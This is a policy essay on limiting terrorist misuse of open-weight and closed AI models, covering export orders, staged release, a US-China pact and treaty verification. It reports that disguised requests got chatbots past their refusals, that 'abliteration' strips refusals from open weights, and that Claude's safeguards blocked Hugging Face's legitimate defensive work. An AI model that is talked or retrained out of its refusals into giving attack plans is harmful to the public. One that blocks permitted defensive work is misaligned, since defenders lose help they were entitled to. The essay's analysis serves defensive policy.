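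Pressure for compulsory tests grew in November, when the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported on an undercover test of four leading American chatbots. All four refused at first but produced workable plans for attacks with conventional weapons once investigators disguised their requests. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, promised a hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release (Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*). Such a law could cover every closed model sold in the United States.

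### Access rules and the June order

Programmes such as Glasswing, which give defenders access to a model before others, don't require foreign agreement, but there has to be a way to decide who counts as a defender. In June 2026 the US government used nationality as the criterion.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*).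 Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who would not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order, which came in an unpublished letter, did all three. It also cut off defenders in allied countries. President Macron told Trump and the heads of both companies that a country able to cut off access overnight would damage its own AI industry as well as its customers.

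Some customers did turn to other companies' models. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, so lower prices probably explain more of the fall than the order does. Still, restricting closed models gives foreign users a reason to choose open-source ones, because no government can switch them off.

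Hugging Face had the same difficulty in July, even though it is an American company. Its staff needed to take apart the attackers' code to see what it did, and Claude's safeguards misclassified this as an attempt to build an exploit, according to CBS News. A government could avoid much of this by having hospitals, software makers and security teams verified before an emergency, based on the work they do. Foreign defenders could qualify too. The list would need protection because thieves would want the approved accounts.

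### Staged release of open weights

A developer doesn't have to choose between keeping a model closed forever and publishing it on the first day. In a staged release, it widens access step by step:

1. The developer and outside specialists test the model.
2. Selected defenders rent access to it.
3. The public rents access, with filters and monitoring.
4. Vetted organisations receive the weights.
5. The developer publishes the weights.

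The developer can go back a step at any point up to the third. The fourth is risky because the model can leak, as Meta's first Llama model did, and the fifth cannot be undone. Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer move to the next step only when a risk assessment shows that it is safe. Z.ai followed a short version of this process with GLM-5.3, but a useful interval would have to be long enough for repairs as slow as PHP's.

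The assessment has to cover what people will do to the model after release. The Combating Terrorism Center article proposes testing, before release, how well a model's refusals survive "abliteration", a technique that finds and cancels the pattern in the weights that produces refusals. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, found in October that abliteration lowered the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on its safety test from 97 to about 3 out of 100 (CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*). The tools are free and can work in minutes on a small model.

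If a regulator required a model's refusals to survive retraining, hardly any current open-weight model would pass. A more practical rule would require testing what the model can do once its refusals are removed, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss-120b. Developers can then reduce that ability by filtering the training data, although Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says that current methods withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining.

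Some proposals target open models after they are published. Tech Against Terrorism opposes banning them and wants stronger action at the places that distribute them, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*. In late September, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The US government could require the site to remove the most dangerous ones, and require companies that run open models for customers to filter requests. Both measures would stop some careless or unskilled people, but a determined group would download the files from a foreign site and run them on its own machines.

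### The July letter and Amodei's reply

More than 70 companies signed a July 2026 letter against prohibiting open weights. They conceded that open models have "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need them, that they make AI easier to inspect, and that they help researchers find and fix flaws.

A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, calling the opposite "at least as likely". He has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models.

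Researchers have learned a great deal about safeguards by experimenting on open models, which supports the letter. But much of what they learned is that the safeguards can be removed, and attackers can run the same experiments without anyone noticing. The letter's argument about defence is stronger, because Hugging Face had just shown that a defender may need a model that nobody else can switch off. A hospital can also run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. The Manhattan Institute points out that hosting companies compete to offer the same published model, which pushes its price down towards the cost of computing.

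The signatories had money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and that many of the other signatories want to limit the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI signed later, while the *New York Times* reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut their prices.

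*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to estimate the harm from publishing a model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. For each type of attack it calculates

extra harm = q × N × P × H

where N is the existing number of attempts, q is the extra attempts that AI makes possible as a fraction of N, P is the chance that such an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from each success. With open weights the total runs from $27 billion to $272 billion. The whole tenfold range comes from different assumptions about how much harm attackers cause already, so the model is a weak basis for choosing between a delay and a ban. It could also be too low, since it ties the number of attacks to the number of human attackers, and one person with automated tools might launch thousands.

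### What Washington and Beijing have restricted

In July the White House was reportedly considering bans on particular Chinese models rather than all of them. By mid-October it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou instead describes smaller measures, including bans on government purchases and Anthropic's technical defences against distillation. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

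Adding a Chinese company to the US export blacklist would make it harder for the company to buy American chips and software, but it wouldn't remove the model files already published. A ban on using Chinese models at home would be easier to enforce against banks and hospitals than against criminals, so it would take the models away from more defenders than attackers. A ban might still make sense for a government worried about hidden flaws in the models, which is a separate problem from proliferation.

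A rule against publishing American weights would also face a court challenge. American courts have treated encryption source code as speech, but people can read and discuss source code in a way they can't with a model's weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. These protections could include clear criteria, a short deadline for decisions and a quick appeal to a judge.

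China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to open and closed models, but they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. No Chinese order against publishing the weights of powerful models is publicly known. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that China will not want models like Mythos to be open if it considers them risky. That is plausible, but the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3 the following month.

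### Why two rivals might agree

China and the United States both have power grids, banks and crowded cities that a terrorist could attack. In the Brookings Institution's collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, Chan proposes three forms of cooperation. The two governments could set common rules for what AI models may help with, to prevent "safety arbitrage", his term for attackers choosing the more permissive country's models. They could exchange information about people who try to misuse models. And they could open a hotline, in case a private group attacks one country and makes the attack look like the other's work.

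The United States and China have made some progress in talks on AI. On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November, but no joint limit on AI models is publicly known. An earlier dialogue in Geneva, in May 2024, produced nothing substantive.

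A simple model shows why a pact on open weights could hold without much trust. Suppose that publishing a dangerous model gains a country b in customers and prestige, and that publication by anyone costs each country h in attacks. A second publication adds no further harm, because attackers already have what they need. If b is 3 and h is 10, each country faces these results:

| | The other country withholds | The other country publishes |
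|---|---|---|
| It withholds | 0 | −10 |
| It publishes | −7 | −7 |

If the other country is going to publish, a country loses less by publishing too. If the other withholds, it does best to withhold as well. Neither has a reason to break the pact as long as it expects the other to keep it. More exactly, if c is the chance that nobody else publishes, withholding is better whenever

c > b / h

which is 30% here. If the gain exceeds the harm, no level of confidence is enough, and each country will publish whatever the other does. The pact therefore depends on both governments believing that a model is really dangerous. It also requires each to control its own companies, because a company collects most of b and bears very little of h.

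The same formula shows that the pact weakens as developers are added. If each of n other developers independently has a 90% chance of withholding, then c is 0.9^n. With eleven others, c is 31%, just enough for the pact to hold. With twelve, it is 28%, and every participant does better to publish. The number of capable developers will grow as training gets cheaper, so a pact between two states could work for a while but would have to admit new members to last. France, home of Mistral, would be an obvious early addition.

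Zheng Lefeng, writing in the same collection as Chan, also doubts that two countries are enough, and would take any shared red lines to the United Nations. His Chinese colleague Qi Haotian suggests starting with small, separate steps, such as matching safeguards for biological and chemical questions, and warns against rules that hold back poorer countries' development. O'Hanlon questions whether any of this can work while the two powers are preparing to fight each other, and argues that China and Taiwan need a settlement both can accept. A war over Taiwan would end the cooperation, but Washington and Moscow agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty while aiming missiles at each other, so rivalry alone doesn't rule out a narrow pact.

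### What a treaty would have to verify

A pact against publishing model weights is unusually easy to monitor, because a published model is visible to everyone. But a violation can't be undone, and a government could publish through a supposed leak and deny responsibility. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on which test results would show that a model is too dangerous to publish, and to let each other check those results without handing over the weights.

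Limits on training require much more inspection. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require owners to register any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform that many operations, while 290 would need only 100 days. The registration limit is set low so that a forbidden run can be caught long before it finishes. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, 10^24 operations will achieve three years from now what 27 times as many achieve today. The training limit would have to keep falling, or the treaty would have to restrict research as well, limiting freedom much more.

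*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also combines slower development, a deal with China and monitoring of computing power. According to a summary in *Five Things* (2026), it relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to keep the deal stable, meaning that a country that cheated would risk losing its data centres. Like the bombing of enrichment plants in Iran, this threat works best against large, fixed sites. It can't reach model weights that have already been copied elsewhere.

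A smaller club might be easier to form. The few states that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could sell them only to countries that accept common rules for releasing AI models, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to reactor sales. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would hold most of the power. A club without China would leave out the main publisher of open weights, and it would lose influence each year as Chinese chips improved.

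### The first major AI-enabled attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to such an event, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions. It defines a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and it concentrates on biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Casper says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that the first major attack will probably involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

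These cases call for different measures.

| Where the attackers got help | What could have made it harder | Could one government do this alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model from a domestic company | Filters, monitoring of users, tests before release | Yes |
| A closed model from a foreign company | The foreign government's rules, or blocking the service | Only partly |
| Published weights that a domestic company runs for customers | Filters and identity checks by that company | Yes, until customers go abroad |
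| Downloaded weights without safeguards | Filtered training data, or a delay in publication | Only if the developer is domestic |
| Any of these | Software patches, DNA screening, backups and medical stockpiles | Largely, for targets at home |

Casper thinks a developer can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly so, by combining several safeguards. The developer can filter dangerous research out of the training data, train the model against huge numbers of automated attacks, check each conversation as it develops, and quietly restrict a customer who keeps asking about biological hazards. The GAO's results suggest that companies had not applied the same care to conventional attacks. Breaking Defense (2026) recommends that they treat those attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

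Terrorists have already used mainstream AI models. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described using these models since 2023 to improve weapons, tactics and security. None of this had reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that AI companies warn about. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also expects AI's effect on terrorism to be cumulative, with propaganda and recruitment among its main uses. Duties on American developers would matter a great deal for these ordinary uses, because a company can detect and cut off a group that depends on models it hosts.

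They would matter much less for open-weight models, which may soon become a more serious problem. In October, Casper thought an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by about Christmas. He thinks a major incident is inevitable eventually, and that the purpose of policy is to make such incidents rarer and easier to survive.

The first attack would also change what governments are willing to do. Breaking Defense warns that it could bring hurried rules on safety filters, data collection and the distribution of models. If the attackers had used a closed model, its developer's records might show what went wrong. If they had run a downloaded model, investigators might never learn which one it was, and domestic companies that had nothing to do with the attack would be the easiest for a government to punish.
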